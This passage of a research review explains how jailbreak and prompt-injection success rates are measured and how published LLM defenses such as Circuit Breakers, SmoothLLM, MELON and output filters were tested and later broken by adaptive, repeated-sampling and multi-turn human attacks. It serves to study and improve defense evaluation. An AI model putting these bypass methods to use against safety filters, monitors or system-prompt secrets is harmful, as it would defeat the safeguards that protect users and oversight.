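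The third experiment used no attack. Llama 2 had scored 0% under all three judges when sent each of the 50 requests once. The researchers then sent each request 100 times in its original wording, at the software's default level of randomness. The ASR rose to 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. One researcher read the responses and estimated that 42% of the requests had received at least one harmful answer.

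Some of this rise surely comes from false positives, since the responses included incoherent text with a few words from the request. The manual estimate suggests that much of the rise is real. If so, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. But the estimate was informal, and the person reading the responses had no fixed criteria for success.

The study has other limits. All three models are small, and Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current commercial systems. The researchers had no independent human labels to check the judges against, and they did not repeat the full experiment or test for statistical significance. With 50 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is larger than many of the gaps in the table but far smaller than the gap for translation. Qwen3-30B helped carry out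 two of the attacks it later judged, persuasion and PAIR, which may have raised those attacks' measured success rates.

### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. A drug trial, however large, would not compare two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measure what it is claimed to measure.

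Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 paper that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for GCG on Llama 2. For each request, the new attack varied the settings that control how the model picks its words, drew 8 responses under each of 49 settings, and kept the most promising of the 392. GCG got only one response per request. With 392 attempts, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once.

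Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of that experiment. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above it, and even a small chance on each try adds up over 49 tries.

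They also sent Llama 2 a set of harmful requests without any attack, 50 times each, with highly random sampling. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that tested 17 jailbreaks on the same model with a similar number of attempts, the best scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but any attack that relies on many attempts should have to beat plain repetition. Nguyen and colleagues recommend the same baseline.

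The choice of requests can make a measurement invalid. The same earlier study listed questions about adult dating apps as harmful, and concluded that OpenAI's ban on political uses was easy to get around. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the study's ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule.

Validity can also fail because a judge is better at reading some models than others. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports for single responses will on average be

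(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

A judge can make one model look more vulnerable than another even when it is equally accurate on both. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models, and the same judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. If it catches 90% of the successes on the first model and counts 30% of the failures as successes, it will report a success rate of 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the second model, it will report 46%. In one published case, two judges often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

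Readers often can't correct for these problems. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. A success rate also omits how much time and computing power the attacker used for each success, which Nguyen and colleagues suggest reporting separately.

### Answers that lose quality

A jailbroken model may give a worse answer than the same model would have given without refusal training. Souly and colleagues found early signs of this when they applied 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training and, separately, to harmless exam questions. Neither test had refusals to overcome, but the jailbreaks that were best at getting past refusals elsewhere tended to lower answer quality the most.

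Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more precisely. It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so they made models refuse questions that have known answers. They told or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, and reworded school math problems to involve subjects such as bombs so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse them on its own. Then they jailbroke the models and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

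(original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

where the jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model did not refuse.

The tax varied widely among the eight attacks tested. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved about 94% of grade-school math problems. PAIR imposed a tax of up to 91%, which would leave the model solving roughly 8%. Filling the prompt with many examples of compliance caused almost no loss of accuracy, and neither did telling the model to disregard the instruction to refuse, so the training or instruction to refuse had not damaged the model's ability. The tax showed no clear relation to the success rate. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

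Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of larger and smaller versions of Llama 3.1 by about as much. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on a series of newer Claude models and found that more capable models lost less. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at the greatest length. The disagreement may be partly due to method, since Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of posing each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Accuracy still fell more on tasks that need several steps of reasoning than on tasks that need only recall, although they regard this pattern as suggestive because they used only five sets of questions.

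Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to cite a model's poor answers as evidence that it is safe. If the trend continues, whether researchers count any attempt to comply or only useful answers should matter less for the strongest models than it did in 2024.

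## How defenses are tested before publication

Defense papers also report attack success rates, but here a low rate is the good result. The rate depends on which attacks the researchers run, the judge, and the number of attempts. An attack success rate of 0% can mean that the defense is strong, or that the researchers didn't try an attack that would have beaten it.

### Static, generic and adaptive tests

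In a static test, researchers run a fixed list of attacks that existed before the defense. A generic automated attack, such as GCG, produces new inputs for the model being tested but uses the same method against every defense. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, adds that the attacker builds the adaptive attack after the defense is complete. Researchers who change their defense in response therefore need a new adaptive attack.

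A filter that blocks prompts that look like gibberish could be tested in three ways. In a static test, its inventors try a list of old GCG strings, which the filter blocks. They could also run GCG again on the protected model, but it would produce more gibberish, which the filter would also block. In an adaptive test, they would change the goal of the search to favor readable text. Only the adaptive test gives much evidence of how the filter would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

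Designing an adaptive attack takes a lot of manual work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen defenses of image classifiers. For each defense, the researchers read the paper for reasons it might still fail, usually wrote a new objective for the attack, ran the attack, and revised it based on what they learned.

### What 100 failed attacks show

Suppose a team tries 100 old jailbreak prompts on its defense and none succeeds. If each had a probability p of succeeding, all 100 would fail with probability (1 − p)^100, which equals 5% when p is about 2.95%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 3%. (A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

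The bound applies only to prompts from the same source. If the team drew its 100 prompts at random from a collection of 10,000, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 300 of the 10,000 would work. But it has learned very little about a prompt that somebody writes after reading the paper. Testing all 10,000 would not fix this, because the new prompt would still come from outside the collection.

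Attackers choose prompts deliberately rather than at random. If 1% of the prompts in a collection work, an attacker can find one that does and use it every time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but someone searching for it deliberately might find it much sooner.

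### Assuming that the attacker knows the defense

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Security researchers apply this idea, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, well beyond ciphers. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning, where it means that a defense should hold against an attacker who knows how it works.

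The defender may still keep a small secret, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. New random numbers for each input qualify, but a single random number added to every output does not, because an attacker could find it by comparing the outputs with the expected ones and then subtract it.

Attackers can be expected to know how a published defense works, since anyone can read the paper. They know less about a commercial product, but they can probe it, and a company can't replace a whole design as easily as a secret key.

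Researchers have sometimes tested a defense against attackers who don't know it exists. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) included such a test only to show that some defenses failed even against these attackers. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who wrote the paper, later regretted not making this clear and discouraged others from citing it to justify such tests.

### A checklist from 2019

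Carlini and colleagues advised researchers defending image classifiers to first state a threat model precise enough that an experiment could prove them wrong, and then try as hard as they can to break their own defense. Running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them to earlier defenses.

Much of the checklist deals with a mundane problem. An attack may fail because of a bug or a bad setting, and the result looks just like a strong defense. Several checks can catch this:

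- Run the attack on an undefended model, or on a defense known to be broken, and confirm that it works there.
- Double the number of steps. If the success rate is still rising, the test stopped too early.
- Confirm that the adaptive attack does better than the ordinary ones. If it does not, the adaptation was probably poor.

The checklist also includes scoring attacks together, counting a request as a success if any of the attacks works on it. Many papers report only the success rate of the best single attack, which can understate what an attacker who tries them all would achieve. If two attacks each succeed on half the requests, but on opposite halves, the best single attack has a success rate of 50%, while an attacker who tries both reaches 100%.

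Researchers should also report how well the defended system handles ordinary inputs, and release their code and models. *Obfuscated Gradients* reports that rebuilding other people's defenses took five times as long as evaluating them. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defense could probably pass every item.

Most of this advice also applies to language models, where handling ordinary inputs includes answering harmless requests. One exception is the check that compares attacks that use the model's gradients (calculations of how a small change to the input would change the output) with attacks that don't. For images, gradient attacks were expected to do better, and if they did worse, the defense was probably just making the gradients useless. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks unreliable against language models and generally recommend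 methods that work directly on text, so a gradient attack doing worse is now only weak evidence of this problem.

### What is harder with language models

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando et al., 2025, retitled for publication at ICML in 2026) argues that one difficulty with language models is that the goal is vague. A program can check whether a classifier mislabeled a picture, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually use another model to judge outputs. A defense that filters outputs much as the judge does can then get a nearly perfect score while missing whatever the judge misses.

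A recent test of prompt defenses has a similar problem. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tried to make a chatbot reveal secrets stored in its system prompt. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells testing tools. They recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks against a filter that blocked responses containing text from the system prompt. But the scoring also counted only exact matches with the secrets, the chatbot's name or passages of the system prompt. A secret in altered form could have passed the filter without being counted, so a result of zero leaks was almost guaranteed.

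Researchers also lack a strong attack that takes little compute. An attacker can change an image slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, and one such step may be enough. Text has to be changed a word or character at a time, and nothing limits what an attacker may write. GCG makes about 256,000 queries to find one short string. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested the best automated text attacks of the time on cases where a successful input was known to exist, and they failed to find it. A defense that withstands such an attack may therefore still be weak. Automated attacks have since improved, but in a 2025 comparison by Nasr and colleagues on selected defenses and scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

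Closed systems are also hard to evaluate, because outsiders can't repeat a test after the developer quietly changes the product, or tell which of several safeguards stopped an attack.

Rando and colleagues also argue that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. They are responding to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They would like more work on narrow, well-defined problems, such as attacks limited to a fixed length. Real attackers would ignore the limit, but a defense that failed even this easier test could be ruled out.

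### Three defense papers

In September 2023, two months after GCG appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested four simple defenses in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The only attack they used was GCG, with its original computing budget, and they adapted it to three of the four defenses.

One defense, a filter for gibberish, caught nearly every ordinary GCG string. When the researchers made GCG favor readable text as well, about a fifth of the strings got past a stricter version of the filter, and about a third did when they also shortened the strings. When they pushed harder for readability, the attack became useless. The filter also blocked almost one in ten harmless prompts. A second defense had another model paraphrase each prompt, which cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%. The researchers showed that an attacker with full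 access to a paraphrasing model could get it to return an attack string unchanged. A third defense broke words into smaller pieces, and the adapted attack did no better against it than ordinary GCG. The last defense, training on harmful prompts written by people, needed no adaptive test because ordinary GCG still succeeded about 95% of the time.

Jain and colleagues interpreted their good results cautiously. They thought filters might work better for text than they had for images, but that someone might soon build a better search algorithm.

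SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and goes with the majority of the resulting responses. It relies on the fact that GCG strings usually stop working after a few characters are changed. The paper's June 2024 revision reports tests against four existing attacks. GCG's success rate fell below 1%, but the success rate of PAIR, which writes prompts in ordinary language, only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4.

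The difference follows from how the vote works. If each of N altered copies is safe with probability α, the probability that at least half are safe is

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies, this is over 99.9% when α is 0.9, but only about 15% when α is 0.3, so voting improves a defense if α is high and worsens it if α is low. Robey and colleagues' guarantee assumes that an attack fails once enough characters change, which is much less plausible for a prompt that works through its meaning.

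Robey and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. GCG could not use gradients through the defense's random changes, so they ran it on a differentiable stand-in and tested the resulting strings on SmoothLLM itself. These strings did no better than ordinary GCG strings. Robey and colleagues treated this as a good sign for the defense, but under the 2019 checklist it is a reason to doubt the attack.

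By 2026, some defense papers focused on adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to check whether each action follows from the user's request. They tested this defense, RETA, with six attacks that revised their planted text based on the agent's behavior. Each attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rates for two small models were 2.92% and 3.75%.

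This test is much broader than the other two, but small. Adaptive attacks were so expensive that the researchers ran them on only 40 cases. A success rate below 10% on 40 cases means at most three successes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. The averages correspond to seven successes for one model and nine for the other over the six attacks. If those all fell on different cases, an attacker who tried all six attacks would have succeeded on 17.5% of the cases for the first model and 22.5% for the second.

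The small sample also affects the paper's comparison with older defenses. On one model, the average success rate of the strongest attack on each defense rose from 21.7% in static tests to 41.8% in adaptive ones. But the static tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used 40 chosen because they were vulnerable, so some of the rise may come from the choice of cases.

### How common adaptive tests are

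No survey appears to have counted how many defense papers include an adaptive attack. Mia and colleagues addressed a different question, finding that 20 of 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys measure jailbreaks only by success rate. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rate 15 earlier detectors on whether they withstand adaptive attacks. They credit only three with doing so, including SmoothLLM, but do not record which of the 15 had been tested against such attacks.

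Complaints that defenses are tested without adaptive attacks are easier to find than counts of how often this happens. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) cites four defense papers that include no adaptive attack, and Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes many academic evaluations as non-adaptive. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about newer systems that control an agent's actions from outside the model. They write in the abstract that all of these systems have faced only static tests, but later mention exceptions, including Progent.

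A count would also be a poor measure of quality, because "adaptive" covers both serious and feeble attempts. The original paper on JBShield, a jailbreak detector, reported that no adaptive attacks succeeded. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) had to design its own adaptive attack because, it reports, the original paper did not describe the attack in detail and no code was public. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a single handwritten adaptive attack. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for ordinary attacks, which again suggests a weak attack. They acknowledge that the test was small and that a stronger attack might do better.

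### Why authors test too little

Adaptive testing is slow and laborious because a single GCG string can take hours to generate on several processors, and somebody has to work out how to adapt the attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) retested several published defenses with attackers who knew them, but reported that it could not do this for one defense within its budget. Static tests are quick, easy to compare across papers, and still useful as a baseline.

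Researchers also find it hard to attack their own work wholeheartedly. Carlini and colleagues point out that people who have spent a long time building a defense easily come to believe in it, especially once the standard attacks have failed, but must then try to prove themselves wrong.

A team that breaks its own defense shortly before a deadline has to repair and retest it, make a weaker claim, or give up on publishing it. If the team had stopped after the static tests, it could have reported an attack success rate near zero. Teams may therefore avoid trying to break their own defenses, but this is an inference from their incentives, since no study seems to have measured how often it happens.

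Reviewers could change those incentives by insisting on what *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* calls a "best-effort attempt" to adapt existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues suggest that authors also spend some time attacking their defense by hand, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses, and that they make it easy for others to try attacking it too.

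### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Jain and colleagues think the standard is unrealistic. They argue that few attackers have full access to a commercial system, and that products such as Apple's Face ID depend heavily on keeping their models' parameters secret. Anyone who has a language model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing requests, so they don't need a jailbreak. Jain and colleagues propose testing defenses against attackers with limited computing power, and valuing defenses that make attacks require much more computation.

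Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that security can rest on the amount of computation an attack requires, as it does in cryptography. But a defense that a cluster of processors can break in a day offers much less protection than a good cipher, which no one has enough computing power to break.

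Making an attack more expensive still stops some attackers, especially those who would have to pay the higher cost for every request. It helps much less against a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. If developing one costs $10,000 and people use it 10,000 times, that comes to a dollar per use. Robey and colleagues compare the 256,000 queries GCG uses per attack string with the 20 or fewer that SmoothLLM typically makes per prompt. But an attacker may be able to reuse a string, while the defender has to make the extra queries for every prompt, including harmless ones.

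A paper that claims a defense makes attacks take more effort should therefore report success rates for several numbers of attempts. In tests by Deep and colleagues, none of the five defenses that relied on the model to protect itself had fully failed after 25 rounds of ten attacks, but all five had leaked their secrets by round 277. Anthropic reported that planted-text attacks on coding agents using Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred.

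Stating the budget would also make later criticism fairer. Under Carlini and colleagues' rules, an attack counts as a break only if it stays within the threat model stated in the defense paper. If a paper claims only that its defense withstands 1,000 queries, an attack that needs a million does not refute that claim.

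## How often published defenses are later broken

Nobody keeps a register of published defenses and what became of them. The nearest substitutes are a few papers that each report attempts to break a collection of defenses. The earliest of these covered defenses meant to keep image classifiers from mislabeling slightly altered pictures, or to detect the alterations.

### Three counts from image classifiers

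In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of altered pictures, taken from the first seven papers to propose such detectors. Attacks tailored to each detector evaded all ten. Five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. One detector caught 98.5% of the pictures altered by an attacker who ignored it. When the attacker took it into account, every attack succeeded with alterations only about 10% larger.

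Carlini and Wagner then joined Anish Athalye to write *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, posted in February 2018, before that year's ICLR conference. They tested defenses from nine papers accepted at the conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine defenses made the model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the underlying errors. The researchers broke six of these completely, and their attack on the seventh, Defense-GAN, succeeded 45% of the time.

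The two methods they could not break both used adversarial training, in which the model trains on altered pictures that an attack generates as training proceeds. In its standard form, training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average, over the training pictures, of

max L(θ; x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ no larger than ε

where x is a picture, y is its correct label and L measures the model's error. The maximum amounts to an attack on the model in its current state, so the model cannot succeed just by learning to resist a fixed list of old attacks.

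These two methods survived partly because their inventors had claimed little. With the better one, by Madry and colleagues, a model labeled 47% of attacked pictures correctly, while an ordinary model labels about 95% of unaltered pictures correctly. With the other, accuracy was 15% against smaller alterations, close to what its inventors had reported. Adversarial training also gives limited protection against kinds of alteration the model did not train on. Combining it with another defense could lower accuracy under attack. One combination was reported to reach 80% but fell to 30%, below what adversarial training achieved alone.

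By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included an adaptive attack (one designed against the particular defense), up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS to see whether the better testing had produced better defenses. They got past all thirteen, and found that most added no robustness. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried.

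Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses before submitting the paper. For twelve of the defenses, the developers acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues did not call the underlying techniques worthless, since a better version of one might still help.

The three papers together broke 30 of 32 defenses at least partly.

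### Twelve defenses of language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested language model defenses in the same spirit. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They picked twelve defenses to cover four techniques:

- Prompting defenses add instructions or markings to the text the model reads. Prompt Sandwiching, for instance, repeats the user's request after any text from outside.
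- Training defenses train the model further on examples of attacks.
- Filters are separate models that screen what goes into the main model or comes out of it.
- Secret-knowledge defenses run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes any of the same actions.

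For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The table compares the success rates of these attacks with earlier rates. "Original" marks a figure from the people who built the defense. "Retest" marks a static test that Nasr and colleagues ran using a stock attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can divert an agent from office tasks. In the retest rows, both rates are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A dash means the text of the paper gives no earlier number.

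| Defense | Type | Main target | Earlier rate | Rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Prompt injection | 28% (retest) | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Prompt injection | 21% (retest) | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Jailbreaks | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | 3.8% (original, Llama 3) | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | – | 100% |
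| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 2% (original) | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Prompt injection | 15% (retest) | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 26% (retest) | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 0% (retest) | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Prompt injection | 28% (retest) | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Prompt injection | Near zero (original) | Bypassed in every case |
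| MELON | Secret knowledge | Prompt injection | 0% (retest) | 89% |

The paper's abstract contrasts attack success rates above 90% for most defenses with the near-zero rates that most of the original papers reported. The contrast is smaller in the retests, because several defenses did badly even against the stock attack. That attack succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting, hardly an improvement on the 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense.

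Some of the defenses did reduce the success of adaptive attacks. On GPT-5 Mini, the automated search succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. A company might value a reduction of that size, but PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini. Their search could use up to 800 queries per scenario, but successful attacks usually needed far fewer, with medians from 13 to 110 depending on the model and defense.

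Keeping a defense's design secret helped a little. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time once the attacking system had the details.

### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote prompt injections against AgentDojo agents in 40 challenges, without being told which models they faced or whether a defense was in place. They beat every challenge, and their successes included 265 attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

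The share of submissions that succeeded was much lower, at most 2.4% on any of six models with MELON in place. This share is a poor measure of a defense because the entrants ranged from experts to beginners and some may have submitted the same text repeatedly. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably comes from who tried each challenge and how much they had practiced. A few rates are listed as 0.0%, which is hard to reconcile with entrants beating every challenge unless those rates were rounded down.

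The automated search and the contest shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while for every scenario at least one entrant succeeded, in some cases with as few as 50 queries. The comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is therefore good evidence that a large group of people will find a successful attack, but weaker evidence that a typical skilled person does better than an automated search.

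### A thinner record for jailbreaks

Ten of the twelve defenses mainly address prompt injection. The other two, Circuit Breakers and RPO (which adds an automatically optimized instruction to the prompt), mainly address jailbreaks. The paper's title mentions both kinds of attack, but its evidence on jailbreaks comes from these two defenses.

Jailbreak results also depend on a judge to decide which attacks succeeded. In the tests of RPO and Circuit Breakers, the attacking system learned partly from an automated judge's scores, so it could have learned to get high scores without jailbreaking the model. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule this out.

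In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) used human attackers to break four jailbreak defenses: Circuit Breakers, a related model called Cygnet, and two other training methods, LAT and DERTA. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) broke the detector JBShield and also describes work by Bailey and colleagues, who got past leading defenses that monitor a model's internal activity. Counting RPO, that makes six named jailbreak defenses with a published break, though two of them, Circuit Breakers and Cygnet, share a method.

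### Circuit Breakers from 2024 to 2025

Circuit Breakers has the best-documented history of the six. Zou, Phan and colleagues (*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, 2024) set out to stop a model from producing harmful text, however the user asked for it. Most of the team came from Gray Swan, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety.

The method works on a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that it computes while processing text. Let h be the original model's representation of a passage and h′ the representation in the model under training. On harmful passages, training minimizes

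max(0, cos(h, h′))

where cos(h, h′) is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. On harmless passages, it minimizes the distance ‖h − h′‖. The model should therefore lose its thread when it starts to write something harmful and otherwise behave as before. Since the trigger is the harmful output and not the form of the request, Zou and colleagues expected the method to work against attacks it had never encountered.

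The results reported for circuit breakers in June 2024 covered plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, including some that required access to the model's internals. Across these ten tests, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. For Cygnet, which combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations, the rate was 0.0% on nine of the ten. According to the abstract, the method works "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks", but the conclusion limits the claim to single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message.

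Gray Swan released the code and models in July. Within days, on July 15, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a LessWrong post by mikes (2024), reported two problems. One was that the refusal rate on harmless prompts written to sound suspicious rose from 4% to 38.5%. Zou and colleagues had reported a rise from 2.2% to 6.2% on ordinary user prompts, and a follow-up in the post's comments found a similar rise on prompts of that kind, from 5.5% to 9%. Both results can be right, since the method seems to increase refusals mainly when prompts contain alarming words.

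The model also failed against attacks unlike those in the original tests. One of these experiments was very small, and a commenter objected that the testers had tuned and evaluated the attack on the same single request. Such a test can show that a weakness exists, but not how often the attack would work.

The same month, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported a 100% attack success rate against both released models. Zou and colleagues had already tried this kind of attack, with success rates of 9.6% on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to it. The attacker directly sets the numbers that represent the words of the prompt, which nobody can do through a chat window. Schwinn and Geisler consider this unrealistically strong for attacks on closed models, and Zou and colleagues had said much the same. The result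 still counts as a break because the original paper had reported low success rates for this kind of attack.

Li and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that also sells this kind of human testing, followed in August with tests in which experienced testers tried to get harmful answers to 240 requests by conversing with the defended models. Up to three people attempted each request, for at most 30 minutes each, and reviewers and a language model checked the results. The testers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests to Cygnet. In the original paper, GCG, PAIR and the other text-only attacks had all scored 0% against it. Against the three defenses with public models, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

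Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than the plain Circuit Breakers model, but the human testers broke Cygnet more often. A defense's ranking against automated attacks may therefore not predict how well it resists people.

Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single messages, so the human tests do not flatly contradict them. About 92% of the successful jailbreaks across the four defenses took more than one message. The other 8% took only one, so the claim covers them, but Li and colleagues do not break that share down by defense in their main results. They warn against reading too much into the gap between people and automated attacks, because the people had several turns and, in some cases, several attempts.

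*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers an explanation for the weakness. It examined one attack that leads a model toward a harmful answer over several turns, and found that models often represented their own harmful replies as closer to benign than to harmful, especially as the conversation grew longer. A circuit breaker reacts to representations of harmful text, so it doesn't react when the model represents that text as harmless.

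The original paper, meanwhile, appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS in December 2024, about five months after the first breaks.

The most damaging result came in October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues reached 100% attack success on the same benchmark, HarmBench, using ordinary text. Their method did not require editing the model's internals and does not appear to depend on long conversations, so neither of the earlier reasons for discounting a break applies. It did use a great deal of computing power. Circuit Breakers has not ended the contest between attackers and defenders, as had been hoped, but it may still make attacks harder, as the 2024 results against standard attacks suggest.

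The exchange seems to have been friendly. Schwinn and Geisler thank the Circuit Breakers team for its help, and the team had limited its own claims in ways that address part of the later criticism.

### The filter that held

In April 2026, Deep and colleagues compared nine chatbot setups, one of which had no defense. The chatbot's system prompt contained three secrets: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. An AI attacker sent ten prompts per round and revised its approach based on the replies.

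Every defense that didn't check the model's output eventually failed when used alone. Screening the user's input lasted 39 rounds before a near-complete leak, and written security rules lasted 49. Marking the user's text with tags lasted 84 rounds. Telling the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's lasted 247, and placing security rules at both the start and end of the prompt lasted 277. Only an output filter alone and a combination of all the defenses, including that filter, had no recorded leaks over 500 rounds. Deep and colleagues repeated this test three times for each setup and reported a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

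The combined defenses did better than the paper's headline suggests. When the researchers removed the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored above 0.10 on a scale where each secret was worth 0.30. The attacker obtained at most the chatbot's name or a few phrases from its instructions. By the paper's own measure, the remaining layers protected all three secrets, though in only one run.

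The output filter is ordinary application code that runs after the model and matches replies against the system prompt. An attacker's prompt may get the model to reveal a secret, but it cannot change the filter's rules. The filter works because the defender knows exactly which strings to look for. Both the filter and the scoring could still miss an encoded secret. Deep and colleagues recommend keeping secrets out of prompts wherever possible, which is safer still.

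Harmful content has no such list of strings, because a model can explain a dangerous procedure in countless wordings and languages or spread it over several replies. Some of the same sentences may also be harmless in a textbook. A filter therefore has to judge meaning, which usually requires another model, such as the classifiers that AI companies train. An attacker can then try to deceive that model too, as Nasr and colleagues did with all four filters they tested. The zero leaks in the April test are therefore encouraging for anyone protecting a password, but they provide almost no evidence about stopping jailbreaks.

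### From these counts to a failure rate

The three image papers and Nasr and colleagues tested 44 defenses and broke 42 (95%) at least partly. Each team chose which defenses to test, and the teams chose differently, so 95% is not a reliable estimate of how many published defenses fail.

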